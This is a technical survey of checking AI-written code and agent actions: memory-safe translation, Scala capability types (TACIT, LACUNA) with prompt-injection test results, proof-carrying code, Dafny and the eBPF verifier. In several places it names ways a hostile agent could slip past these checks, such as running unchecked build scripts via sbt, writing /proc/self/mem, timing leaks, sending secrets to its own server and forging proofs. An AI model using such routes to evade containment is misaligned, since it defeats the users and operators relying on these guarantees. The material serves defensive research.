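Larger programs need better tests. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), Wang, Paulsen and colleagues translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Their agents stripped each interpreter down to a minimal version, translated that, and restored features one by one. All six translations passed every test the agents had seen, but only 62% to 92% of the tests they had not seen. The researchers also put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, before translating it, and the Rust version had none of the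 memory errors among them. Most of the translated programs took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to run as the originals.

Wallach asks what equivalence means when the old code is the only specification. A C program that prints its first argument may crash if it is run without one, and a good translation probably shouldn't reproduce the crash. Somebody has to decide which behavior to keep, but memory safety holds either way.

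### Memory errors in the field

The largest body of field data comes from Android. Google (2025) reports that memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Wallach puts the share at roughly 70% for critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. Google's count covers changes to the Android platform in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, including third-party open-source code.

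Memory-safety bugs can fall as a share of all vulnerabilities just because other kinds become more common, so the number per line of code is a more useful measure. *Rust in Android*, a summary of Google's findings, reports that Rust code had about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ code. Engineers also rolled back Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

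The factor of 1,000 is probably not a good forecast for AI translations. A ratio that large must be based on very few Rust bugs, so one or two more would change it a lot. Android's Rust is also newer than much of its C, so attackers have had less time with it. Engineers presumably wrote most of it in Rust from the start, without the thousands of raw pointers that Bun inherited from Zig. Rust still seems safer, since even a much smaller advantage would be large.

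The exception in Google's data was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, that could have let an attacker run code on the phone (The Hacker News, 2025). Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have made it unexploitable, which is a good reason to keep defences outside the program too.

### Making the existing C safe

Owners of old code can also leave the source alone and change the compiler. Fil-C is a compiler and runtime for C and C++ that attaches to each pointer a hidden capability, an unforgeable record of the memory that pointer may use. The program checks that record at every access and panics if the access isn't allowed. A garbage collector keeps freed memory from being reused while old pointers to it remain. According to tl;dr sec's *Winning the AI Cyber Race, SAST at LinkedIn, Detection Engineering* (2025),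 many programs run on Fil-C unmodified, including the Python interpreter and OpenSSH, and all of a Linux system's software above the kernel can be built with it.

Compiling the original C with Fil-C avoids the equivalence problem almost entirely, because nobody has rewritten the program. However, the program may run more slowly, with most benchmarks from 2025 showing a slowdown between nothing and a factor of four. All code in the process, including libraries, must also be compiled with Fil-C, which rules out closed-source components. Memory bugs stay in the program until some input triggers one and stops the server, whereas a Rust compiler would have reported the mistake to the code's author.

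For a stable program with few tests and no great need for speed, Fil-C looks like the better choice. Translation makes more sense for code that people will keep changing, because the Rust compiler checks each change.

Recent Apple processors also tag blocks of memory and halt a program whose pointer carries the wrong tag. But this protection depends on the processor, so the same program lacks it on an older computer.

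### Proofs about unsafe blocks

For the blocks that must stay, the requirement has an exact form. A module $M$ that contains `unsafe` code is *sound* if

$$\forall C\in\mathrm{Safe}:\ C[M]\ \text{has no undefined behaviour}$$

Here $C$ is any program that uses $M$ and contains no `unsafe` code of its own, and $C[M]$ is the combined program. The bug report showed that `PathString` was unsound by giving a $C$ for which $C[M]$ has undefined behavior.

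Testing can find violations of memory safety. The Rust tool Miri runs a program and reports any use after free, out-of-bounds access or data race on the paths it executes. Bun's team now runs Miri on a growing part of its code.

To prove soundness, someone has to write down the conditions each unsafe operation needs, for example that the bytes at an address belong to an object still in use. The proof then shows that the module's types and private data guarantee these conditions on every call. Programmers have traditionally recorded them in comments that no tool checks. A 2026 talk from the Lean project attributes about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code. It describes Anneal, a Google project in which developers write the conditions in a form that Lean can check. A companion tool, Aeneas, translates the surrounding safe Rust into Lean.

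Google's coding agent Antigravity has written unsafe Rust and proved it sound with Anneal, but that was a demonstration, and nobody has reported anything similar for a program like Bun. Calls to C++ are likely to be a bigger obstacle than finding the proofs. Many of Bun's remaining unsafe blocks make such calls, and Anneal takes its descriptions of these opaque operations as axioms, so a wrong description of what the C++ does would make the proof worthless.

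### Checking anywhere

Memory safety is the easiest requirement to check without relying on the agent's sandbox, because the specification is the same for every program and the compiler needs only the source code. A company that receives a Rust program from an agent can recompile it on its own machine and ban `unsafe` in its own build command, where the agent can't remove the ban. The company doesn't have to know where the agent worked or trust the agent's report.

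Even if a project's own code contains no `unsafe` blocks, its memory safety still depends on its libraries and the compiler. Rust's standard library contains many `unsafe` blocks, and the compiler has known bugs that let safe code corrupt memory. Honest programmers rarely trigger these bugs, but a hostile generator could do so deliberately. Proof languages also rely on software that can have bugs, as an overflow in Lean's runtime has shown. Building a Rust project can run scripts that the project supplies, so anyone checking code from a hostile source should build it in a sandbox.

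Safe Rust's memory safety assumes that a program can't change its own memory through the operating system. On Linux, a program can do this by opening the special file `/proc/self/mem` and writing to it. Safe Rust allows this because the compiler treats it as an ordinary file write. Full memory safety therefore depends slightly on limiting which files a program can open. Limits that rely on capabilities inside a program also depend on memory safety, because corrupted memory could forge those capabilities.

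Most program failures have nothing to do with memory. Wallach notes that a panic from one unhandled empty value led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, and that a faulty parser is dangerous in any language because programs base security decisions on its output. The download handler would still leak invoices if an agent rewrote it in safe Rust, because opening the wrong file doesn't break Rust's memory rules.

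## Bounded effects by types: agents that write Scala

Rust's types track ownership of memory, but not which files a function opens. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, can track file access. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit what an agent can do. In the paper's system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), the agent acts by submitting short Scala programs, each of which runs only if the compiler accepts it.

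TACIT handles code that an agent runs to carry out a task, such as comparing some contracts and saving a summary. Unlike the C compiler and the Rust version of Bun, which were products for other people to run, this code is usually not needed afterward. The person who sets up TACIT states the requirements partly in a configuration file and partly in the types of a library that the agent's code must use to reach files, commands and the network. Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may be fully hostile.

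### Recording capabilities in types

A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to perform a given action. In Scala, capabilities are ordinary objects that a program can pass to functions. A program can write to a file only if it has the object that stands for that file. Older object-capability languages such as E also work this way, but they enforce the rule only at run time. Capture checking lets the compiler enforce it before the program runs, because a value's type lists the capabilities that the value can use.

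Suppose `f` is a file and the function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` writes text to it. An ordinary type would record only that the function takes text and returns nothing useful. With capture checking, the type is `String ->{f} Unit`. The part in braces is the capture set, which lists every capability the function might use. A function with an empty capture set is pure, so it can compute a result from its argument but can't write a file, send a message or print.

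The compiler infers capture sets. If another function calls this one, `f` goes into that function's capture set too, so an agent can't hide the file by wrapping the call in more code. Where a program expects a function with a certain capture set, the compiler rejects any function that uses something outside it. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a function that accepts only tasks of type `() ->{net} Unit`, which may use the network connection `net` and nothing else. When a caller passes in a task that reads a secret file and sends the contents over `net`, the compiler rejects the program because the file system isn't in the set.

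### Keeping a file capability inside its block

The library function that opens files has this signature, slightly simplified:

```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The agent's code specifies a directory (`root`) and supplies a block of code. The library creates a `FileSystem` capability for that directory, passes it to the block and cancels it when the block finishes. The `^` makes the compiler track the capability, and `T` is the block's return type.

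An agent could try to keep the capability by returning a function that uses it later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/srv/files") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("q3.txt").read()
}
```

The returned function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`. `T` would have to be that type, and `T` is also the type of the variable `later` outside the block. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so it can't appear in a type outside, and the compiler rejects the program. If the block returned the file's text instead, `T` would be plain `String` and the compiler would accept the program.

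The type of each file handle also includes the `FileSystem` it came from, so handles can't escape the block either. In one benchmark run, an agent tried to return a list of handles from the block, and the compiler rejected the code.

TACIT checks the kinds of effect a program can have before admitting it, but the types don't check which path the code opens. The library does that at run time and throws an exception if the path is outside `root`. With `/srv/files` as the root, a request for `../invoices/4471.pdf` would compile and then fail. The library follows symbolic links before comparing paths, according to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation.

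The file capability is also fairly coarse, because the same handle allows reading, writing and deleting. A program that only needs to read a directory can therefore delete its contents. *System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac et al., 2026) has since extended Scala's types to distinguish read-only use from full use, which could let a later library separate the two.

### Working on secrets without seeing them

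An agent that works with private files has to read them and contact the company that hosts its model. Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox that permits both can't stop the agent from sending the files to the company, because each step is allowed on its own.

TACIT handles this with a type called `Classified`. The person who sets it up lists the secret paths. When the agent's code reads one of them, the library returns the text inside a `Classified` wrapper that the code can't open. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the hidden text and returns the result in a new wrapper. The function must be pure.

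The compiler accepts this program, assuming the invoices are on the secret list:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/srv/invoices/4471.txt")
  println(invoice.map(text => text.length))
}
```

The agent receives only the line `Classified(****)`. The user can see the real length through a separate output channel that doesn't feed back to the agent's model.

The compiler rejects this one:

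```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/srv/invoices/4471.txt")
  invoice.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Printing requires a capability for output, so the function passed to `map` has a nonempty capture set. The compiler reports a type mismatch and nothing runs, including the code that reads the file.

The requirement behind this has an exact form, called noninterference. Write $\mathrm{view}(P,s)$ for everything the agent's model receives when program $P$ runs on a secret $s$. Then

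$$\forall s_1,s_2:\quad \mathrm{view}(P,s_1)=\mathrm{view}(P,s_2)$$

The model receives the same data whatever the secret is, so the data reveals nothing about the secret. This requirement compares two runs of the program, so a monitor that watches one run can't fully enforce it, but a type checker can because it examines the code.

Exceptions could break the equation. If a function crashed only when the secret began with a certain letter, the agent would learn something about the secret from whether the program crashed. According to *Safe Mode*, a page of Scala's official reference, exceptions are too common for types to track them all. TACIT therefore catches them at run time and hides any failure that occurs while a function is working on a secret.

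Pure functions can count or reformat text, but many useful tasks need a language model. TACIT lets the agent's program send a `Classified` text to a second model that the user trusts, typically one running locally, and the reply comes back in a wrapper. The agent can then have a secret contract summarized and the summary saved to another secret file without reading either. The types can't check that the second model's service doesn't keep the text it receives, so whoever runs the service must ensure this.

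### Three properties

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language the agent writes in. *Capability safety*, which requires memory safety, means that code can't forge a capability or hide that it needs one. *Capability completeness* means that every safety-relevant effect requires a capability, except for effects, such as exceptions, that TACIT contains at run time. *Local purity* means that the types can restrict a computation to a stated set of capabilities, which may be empty.

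Ordinary Scala lacks the first two. A type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so it could relabel `String ->{f} Unit` as `String -> Unit` and hide the file. Reflection looks up parts of a program by name while it runs, so it could reach functions that the compiler never checked. The standard `println` prints without asking for any capability. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, a subset of Scala that forbids all three. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* introduces safe mode as an experimental feature for agent-generated or other untrusted code.

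Programs in safe mode can call only libraries that are written in safe mode or marked `@assumeSafe`. The mark works much like Rust's `unsafe`, because the programmer vouches for code that the compiler can't check. Scala's reference gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message before sending it. Agent code can call this function but not the underlying mail system. The agent can't use the mark itself, as VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* explains, because it could then declare its own code safe.

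An earlier version of TACIT's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, describes a validator that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns in place of safe mode. Searching for patterns is weaker than a type check, because programmers can often write the same action in a form that no pattern matches. The newer documentation lists safe mode as on by default, alongside the validator.

### Leaks with and without the types

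Odersky and colleagues tested the system by giving agents a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys (passwords that programs use) and internal documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for a total of 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user tried to get the secrets directly, by asking for them or by posing as someone with authority. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with them as plain text.

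| Model | Leak-free with `Classified` | Leak-free without | Tasks done with | Tasks done without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the types, Claude leaked secrets in two trials, both involving a user who posed as someone else. MiniMax leaked them in 11, and in eight of those the user had asked directly or posed as someone else. So protection depended on the model's training when the types were absent. Claude's lower task score without the types may be an artifact of the setup, since Claude often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

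The perfect scores are good evidence that TACIT works as designed against familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Most of the injections tried to persuade the model, for example by claiming that the secrets were only test data, and the more technical ones supplied ready-made code for reading the secret files. None of the injections described targeted a bug in the compiler or the library. The researchers also counted a leak only if secret content appeared in the agent's output, so they would have missed a secret that an agent sent straight to a server.

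Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark that simulates banking, office work, team messaging and travel booking. One attack succeeded in 1,926 injection trials with two models. In that trial the agent did what the user had asked but also repeated public text containing the attacker's suggestion. TACIT's policy allows public text to reach the user, so the agent broke no rule. Odersky and colleagues blame AgentDojo's scoring, which looks for certain words in the answer. The types do not seem to be at fault, but a user could still act on a planted suggestion, and no limit on capabilities would prevent that.

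### What the restrictions cost

On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, agents writing Scala did slightly better than agents calling tools in the usual way, even though Scala with capture checking is rare in their training data. The gain was between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points across three models and two kinds of customer service. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data types and the compiler's error messages for the gain. At most 8% of the programs in any setting needed a retry after an error.

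On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. The difference is five issues, which could easily be due to chance.

The τ²-bench results mostly measure how writing typed Scala affects performance, since the functions that agents called there mention no capabilities or secrets in their types. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent reached files and commands through tracked capabilities, so that result also partly reflects the restrictions. The AgentDojo tasks better show the effect of keeping information secret, because most of the information there came in `Classified` wrappers. Agents using TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of the users' tasks, depending on the model and the setting.

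The paper calls TACIT's results comparable to those of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks sensitive data while the program runs, but this holds only in some settings. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much either defence reduces task completion.

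### How independent the guarantee is

Odersky and colleagues describe the guarantee as independent of the model. This seems right for the types, because the compiler applies the same rules whoever wrote the code. The guarantee still depends on the compiler, the library, the software that runs the compiled program, and how TACIT is set up.

Researchers have proved part of what the compiler relies on. *What's in the Box* (2025) proves in Lean that a small model of capture checking is sound and that capabilities stay within their scope. Xu and colleagues proved, also in Lean, that a well-typed program in their extended model touches only what its capture sets allow. These proofs cover simplified languages rather than the Scala compiler, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument.

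A sound type system can also miss an effect if a library function has the wrong type. Pham and colleagues found an example in Scala's standard library, where `Try` runs a piece of code and stores either the result or the exception. Its earlier type declared the stored value pure, although reading it can throw the exception again. This mistake concerned exceptions and probably wouldn't have exposed a file, but a similar mistake in TACIT's library could expose one.

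The guarantee covers only the code that goes through TACIT. Claude Code and similar agents have their own tools for running commands and editing files, and the project's documentation recommends turning these off. Otherwise a hostile agent could use them instead of writing Scala.

External commands are a larger gap. TACIT lets the user permit certain programs, but Scala's types don't restrict what those programs do once they start. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs Scala code from the project's build files. An agent that can edit those files and then start `sbt` can run code that the safe-mode compiler never checked. This problem will come up often, because a coding agent that can't build or test its work is much less useful.

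Several other limits depend on settings:

- The library treats a file as secret only if its path matches a listed pattern, so a password in an ordinary file reaches the agent as plain text.
- Newer versions let a program send a `Classified` text to a permitted network host. If the user sets no list of hosts, the documentation states, the only limit is the list in the agent's own code. On that description, a hostile agent could name its own server, so users with secrets to protect need to set the list.
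- `Classified` keeps secret files from being read but not from being changed. By default an agent can overwrite one, including the file that controls who may log in to the machine.

Even with good settings, timing can still leak information about a secret. A pure function can take longer when the secret has some property, and the agent may notice the delay. Odersky and colleagues mention this as a way to leak a single bit, but an agent that can repeat it many times could presumably recover a short password. TACIT can set a time limit on each program, though according to Glama a program that only computes may keep running in the background after the limit.

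The types also don't ensure that the agent's work is correct. An agent can still write a wrong summary or delete the wrong file in a directory it has permission to change.

Odersky and colleagues advise combining TACIT with a sandbox for deployments where security is critical. VirtusLab also recommends using both. The sandbox would contain external commands and any bug in the compiler or the software that runs the code, and the types would control where secrets go within the sandbox. TACIT's guarantee about secrets holds in any properly configured installation, with or without a container around it.

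### LACUNA: a typed gap in a larger program

In TACIT, the agent decides what program to write next. *LACUNA*, by an overlapping team at the Swiss university EPFL, applies the same kind of check inside a program that a developer has written. The developer leaves a gap such as `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`, and when the program reaches it, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it at that point, so the code must produce a whole number (`Int`) and can use only the variables and functions available there.

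In one example, the model wrote code to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejected the code, so none of it ran and the balance stayed at 100. The model then normally gets the error message and another try.

With capture checking on, the agent's permissions are the capabilities available at the gap, so a developer can provide a network connection at one gap and withhold it at the next. Gaps also make work on secrets more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function it passes to `map` before the secret's contents are known. LACUNA allows a gap inside that function, and a trusted local model fills the gap after reading the secret. The compiler still requires the new code to be pure.

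The protection is only as tight as the permissions the developer gives. On the AgentDojo tasks, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded against LACUNA, compared with one against TACIT. *LACUNA* attributes such successes to the model misusing capabilities that the task needed. But agents using LACUNA completed more of the users' tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and setting.

LACUNA's results on τ²-bench were worse than TACIT's. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. The paper describes these results as "on par", but the gap is large, and it suggests that TACIT's small gains on this benchmark depended on its setup and choice of models. Models that are weaker at programming did worse still. On one group of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote, so most of its turns accomplished nothing.

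## Bounded effects by proof: Dafny file handling and the eBPF verifier

TACIT works only if the agent writes Scala. An older method works for code in any language, including machine code. Whoever supplies the code attaches a proof that the code stays within certain limits, and the computer checks the proof before running the code.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee developed proof-carrying code for programs that users install in an operating system's kernel, where code runs fast but one stray write can crash the whole machine (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presents the general version.

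The host, the computer that will run the code, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations, the condition each one needs, and what the host guarantees when it starts the code. The producer writes the code and a proof that it follows the policy. The host works out from the code exactly what must be true for the code to follow the policy, and checks that the proof establishes it. The host can then run the code any number of times without further checks.

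The host doesn't need to know who wrote the code. It derives the statement to be proved, so a hostile producer can't substitute an easier one. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still follows the policy.

Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel table in which each entry holds a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel starts the program with the entry's address in register $r_0$. With $\mathrm{rd}(a)$ for "address $a$ is safe to read" and $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ for "safe to write", the kernel guarantees

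$$\mathrm{rd}(r_0)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{rd}(r_0+8)\ \wedge\ (\mathrm{tag}\neq 0\Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0+8))$$

Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes the data word. The host works backward from the end. The write needs $\mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)$, but the test before it means that this matters only when the tag isn't zero. Reading the tag needs $\mathrm{rd}(r_0)$. The statement to prove is therefore

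$$\mathrm{rd}(r_0)\ \wedge\ (\mathrm{tag}\neq 0\Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0+8))$$

which follows directly from the kernel's guarantee. A program that skips the test needs $\mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)$ whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow, so nobody can write a valid proof for it.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic. The kernel checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters for the BSD Packet Filter, where the kernel interprets each instruction and checks memory accesses as the filter runs.

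Producing the proofs was the hard part. The proof for a program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding one can be difficult. Necula doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size and hoped that compilers would eventually generate the proofs.

### A file path with a proof

Language models became another possible source of proofs. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) point out that a model provider is much like Necula's producer. It has plenty of computing power, and its customers have no particular reason to trust it, so it could produce the proofs and leave customers only to check them.

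Kamran and colleagues' prototype uses Dafny, a language in which programmers attach preconditions to methods and a verifier tries to prove, before the program runs, that every call meets them. The generated code can reach the file system only through seven operations: `Open`, `Join`, `Read`, `Write`, `Copy`, `Flush` and `Seek`. The user picks safety properties from a list, such as "no path contains `..`", and these become preconditions on the operations. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand.

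In the test task, the model had to write a method that appends a file name to `/home/user/documents/`. The relevant operation is `Join`, shown here with only its main conditions on the file name `f`:

```dafny
method Join(p: path, f: file) returns (result: path)
  requires f != "" && !has_dangerous_pattern(f)
  requires is_valid_file_name(f) && has_valid_file_length(f)
```

GPT-4's answer, also condensed, was:

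```dafny
method CreateFullPath(name: string) returns (full: string)
  requires name != "" && !has_dangerous_pattern(name)
  requires is_valid_file_name(name) && has_valid_file_length(name)
{
  full := Join("/home/user/documents/", name);
}
```

The verifier has to prove that the method's own preconditions guarantee those of `Join`:

$$\forall n:\ \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{CreateFullPath}}(n)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{Join}}(\texttt{"/home/user/documents/"},\,n)$$

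GPT-4's first attempt passed, used about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents. When Kamran and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task in Python with no safety properties, it wrote a function that accepts `../../etc/passwd`.

The proof was easy because GPT-4 copied the conditions from `Join` into its own method, `CreateFullPath`. This is legitimate, but it means that callers of `CreateFullPath` must establish the conditions, and eventually so must the code that receives the name from a visitor. Since a visitor could type anything, that code has to test the name with an `if` statement, and the verifier then accepts the call inside that branch. If someone compiles `CreateFullPath` and calls it from ordinary Python, nothing enforces the conditions and `../../etc/passwd` gets through.

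A model could also pass verification by writing contradictory preconditions. No call could satisfy them, so the verifier would accept any method body. Kamran and colleagues checked for this by adding `assert false` to the body, which the verifier accepts only if the preconditions are impossible to satisfy.

The experiment covered one task and used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Models still failed at most proofs about code in 2025. Since then, Google's Antigravity has proved unsafe Rust sound, as mentioned in the section on memory safety, and agents have written the much larger proofs for the compression library in the next section. A proof this short would be easy for a current agent.

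### What a narrow proof covers

Proving a safety property is easier than proving that a program is correct. As with memory safety, a team can state a rule such as "no path leaves this directory" once and apply it to every program. Kamran and colleagues also expected the proofs to be easier for models, because proofs of the same property are similar across programs.

However, the policy constrains the text of a path, not its real location, which the download handler's specification covered. A path that meets every condition on `Join` can still lead outside `/home/user/documents/` if that directory contains a symbolic link to another one. The policy also doesn't limit how much a program writes, so a verified program could fill the disk. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that code with a valid safety proof can still have harmful side effects that its specification can't express.

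The guarantee also requires every effect to pass through the checked operations. Kamran and colleagues assume this and say it is relatively easy to enforce in Dafny, because programs reach the operating system through a library. A hostile generator could bypass verification by declaring methods written in other languages, whose behavior the verifier doesn't check, or by using an `assume` statement to have a condition accepted without proof. A host that receives Dafny code from an untrusted agent has to reject both.

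### The eBPF verifier

Linux has used a related method on ordinary servers for more than ten years. Administrators load small eBPF programs into the running kernel to filter network traffic, measure performance or enforce security rules. These programs come without a proof, so each time someone loads one, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it and has to establish its safety itself.

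The eBPF verifier examines bytecode, the simple instructions that a compiler produces from source code (*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024). Its verdict therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the program, in which language, or whether the compiler worked properly. Once the verifier accepts a program, the kernel translates it into machine code. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow, and terminates on every input.

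According to the kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates every instruction along the paths through the program. It records whether the program has written to each register and whether the register holds a number or a pointer. It rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it. If a program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the result as a plain number, which the program can't use as an address.

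For numbers, the verifier tracks the smallest and largest possible values and any individual bits that are certain. Branches narrow the range. If a program tests whether an unsigned number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on the path where the test succeeds, and the maximum becomes 8 on the other. The same method makes it safe to read network packets, whose length the program doesn't know in advance:

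```c
if (data + 14 > data_end)
    return 0;
type = *(u16 *)(data + 12);
```

The last line reads bytes 12 and 13 of the packet. The program reaches that line only if the packet has at least 14 bytes, so the verifier accepts the read. Without the first two lines, the verifier would reject the program.

The number of paths can double at every branch, so the verifier skips some of them. Suppose it has accepted the rest of a program from a given instruction onward, with a register holding any value from 0 to 100. If another path reaches that instruction with the register holding a value from 0 to 50, and nothing else differs, the verifier doesn't need to continue along it.

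An eBPF program affects the rest of the kernel mainly by calling functions from a fixed list. The list depends on the type of program, so a network filter can call different functions than a performance tracer can. The verifier checks the arguments of each call. Kamran and colleagues had to assume that all effects pass through the checked operations, but the kernel enforces this for eBPF programs.

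The verifier still enforces only a narrow policy. It accepts a filter that discards every packet a server receives, because the filter uses memory safely and terminates. It also doesn't check whether a tracing program should have access to the data it collects. An administrator who loads an agent's eBPF program knows that it probably won't crash the kernel, but still has to find out what it does.

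### Why safe programs fail the check

The verifier tracks each register's range separately and loses most relationships between registers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes two stack traces (records of which functions are running) one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first write takes up $s$ bytes, where $s$ is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte $s$ and writes at most $800-s$ bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest:

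$$s+(800-s)=800$$

The verifier records that the starting point is between 0 and 800 and that the length is between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives

$$[0,800]+[0,800]=[0,1600]$$

so the verifier concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600, and it rejects a program that is perfectly safe.

Jia, Qin and colleagues, in *Rex*, identify the rejection of safe programs as a significant usability issue. According to Cai and colleagues, a harmless change in how the compiler arranges the code can get a program rejected. Alden (2025), in *In search of a stable BPF verifier*, reports that new kernel versions sometimes break existing eBPF programs, so an agent that has loaded its program on one machine can't promise that it will load on another. If the new kernel's verifier rejects the program, the program never runs, which is inconvenient but safe.

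A more precise analysis would make the kernel slower and more complicated. Hao Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of patches proposed for Linux, instead brings back Necula's division of labor for the difficult cases. The verifier does its usual analysis. When it can't establish a safety condition $C$ on a path with known facts $P$, it writes down the claim that something could go wrong:

$$\varphi = P\wedge\neg C$$

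For the stack traces, leaving out some conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, $P$ is $0\le s\le 800$ and $C$ is $s+(800-s)\le 800$. A solver outside the kernel then proves that $\varphi$ can't be true. The proof here has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and its main step simplifies $s+(800-s)$ to 800. The kernel only has to check the steps. Cai and colleagues report that this approach and a similar one, in which the compiler prepares the proofs in advance, have let the verifier accept thousands of safe programs it previously rejected.

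### Bugs in the checkers

The eBPF verifier is part of the trusted base, and it has had many bugs. In some cases it computed the wrong range for a value and accepted a program that could read or write kernel memory it should not have reached. Attackers with an ordinary account could use such a bug to take over the machine. Linux distributions have responded by generally allowing only privileged users to load eBPF programs. This gives up much of the original benefit, since the verifier was supposed to make it safe to accept programs from people the administrator doesn't trust.

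Proofs can move this risk to the code that checks them. Necula's method depends on the checker being simple enough to trust, and the one in Sun's framework, about 5,000 lines of C, evidently wasn't. Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs while describing it formally. Some of its algebra rules were wrong, some kinds of proof step were accepted without checking their stated conclusions, and other bugs caused memory errors. Cai and colleagues showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel.

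They wrote a replacement, Keel, in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if $\varphi$ is impossible. They also proved that the C version uses memory safely and runs in time proportional to its input size. In a set of 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted every valid one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 that the old checker had wrongly rejected. It also rejected the forged ones and was 1.3 times faster overall.

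Keel's trusted base still includes the C compiler, a description of how the kernel's functions behave, and the verifier itself. The verifier is the most worrying of these because it requires a proof only when its own analysis can't show that an operation is safe. If a verifier bug makes an unsafe operation look safe, Keel never checks that operation. A design on the programme of the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would use a smaller proof language built specifically around eBPF's rules.

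### Checking an agent's plan

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), programming-language designer Erik Meijer proposed that agents should have to prove a plan safe before carrying it out. Unlike eBPF programs, these plans are usually for a single task. Meijer starts with an agent that a user has asked to summarize some emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the summary to an outside address. An agent that chooses each action after reading the last result may well follow that instruction.

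Meijer has the model write the whole plan first, as a list of tool calls with placeholders for their results. For example, a plan might fetch the mail, summarize it and return the summary. The email can't add a step because it arrives after the plan is fixed. A malicious user or a misleading tool description could still get a bad step into the plan, so a checker compares the plan with a policy before anything runs. In Meijer's example, nothing from the fetched mail may reach the body of an outgoing message unless the recipient belongs to the company. Existing program-analysis tools can search a plan for a path that breaks this rule.

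Another example shows how hard it is to write down what the user wants. The user asks for the deletion of `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model plans a single call that deletes `*.txt`. If the plan only has to ensure that those two files are gone, it is correct. The specification also needs a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. With $F$ for the set of files before the plan runs and $F'$ for the set afterward, the full requirement is

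$$F' = F\setminus\{\texttt{foo.txt},\ \texttt{bar.txt}\}$$

Meijer attaches a frame condition to the deletion tool, stating that it leaves files alone if they don't match the pattern, and says that the `*.txt` plan then fails the check. But with only that condition the plan still passes, because deleting `*.txt` removes the two named files and leaves all other kinds of file alone. It fails only if the plan has its own frame condition, like the one above. The tool's condition is also needed to prove that the correct plan leaves the other files in place.

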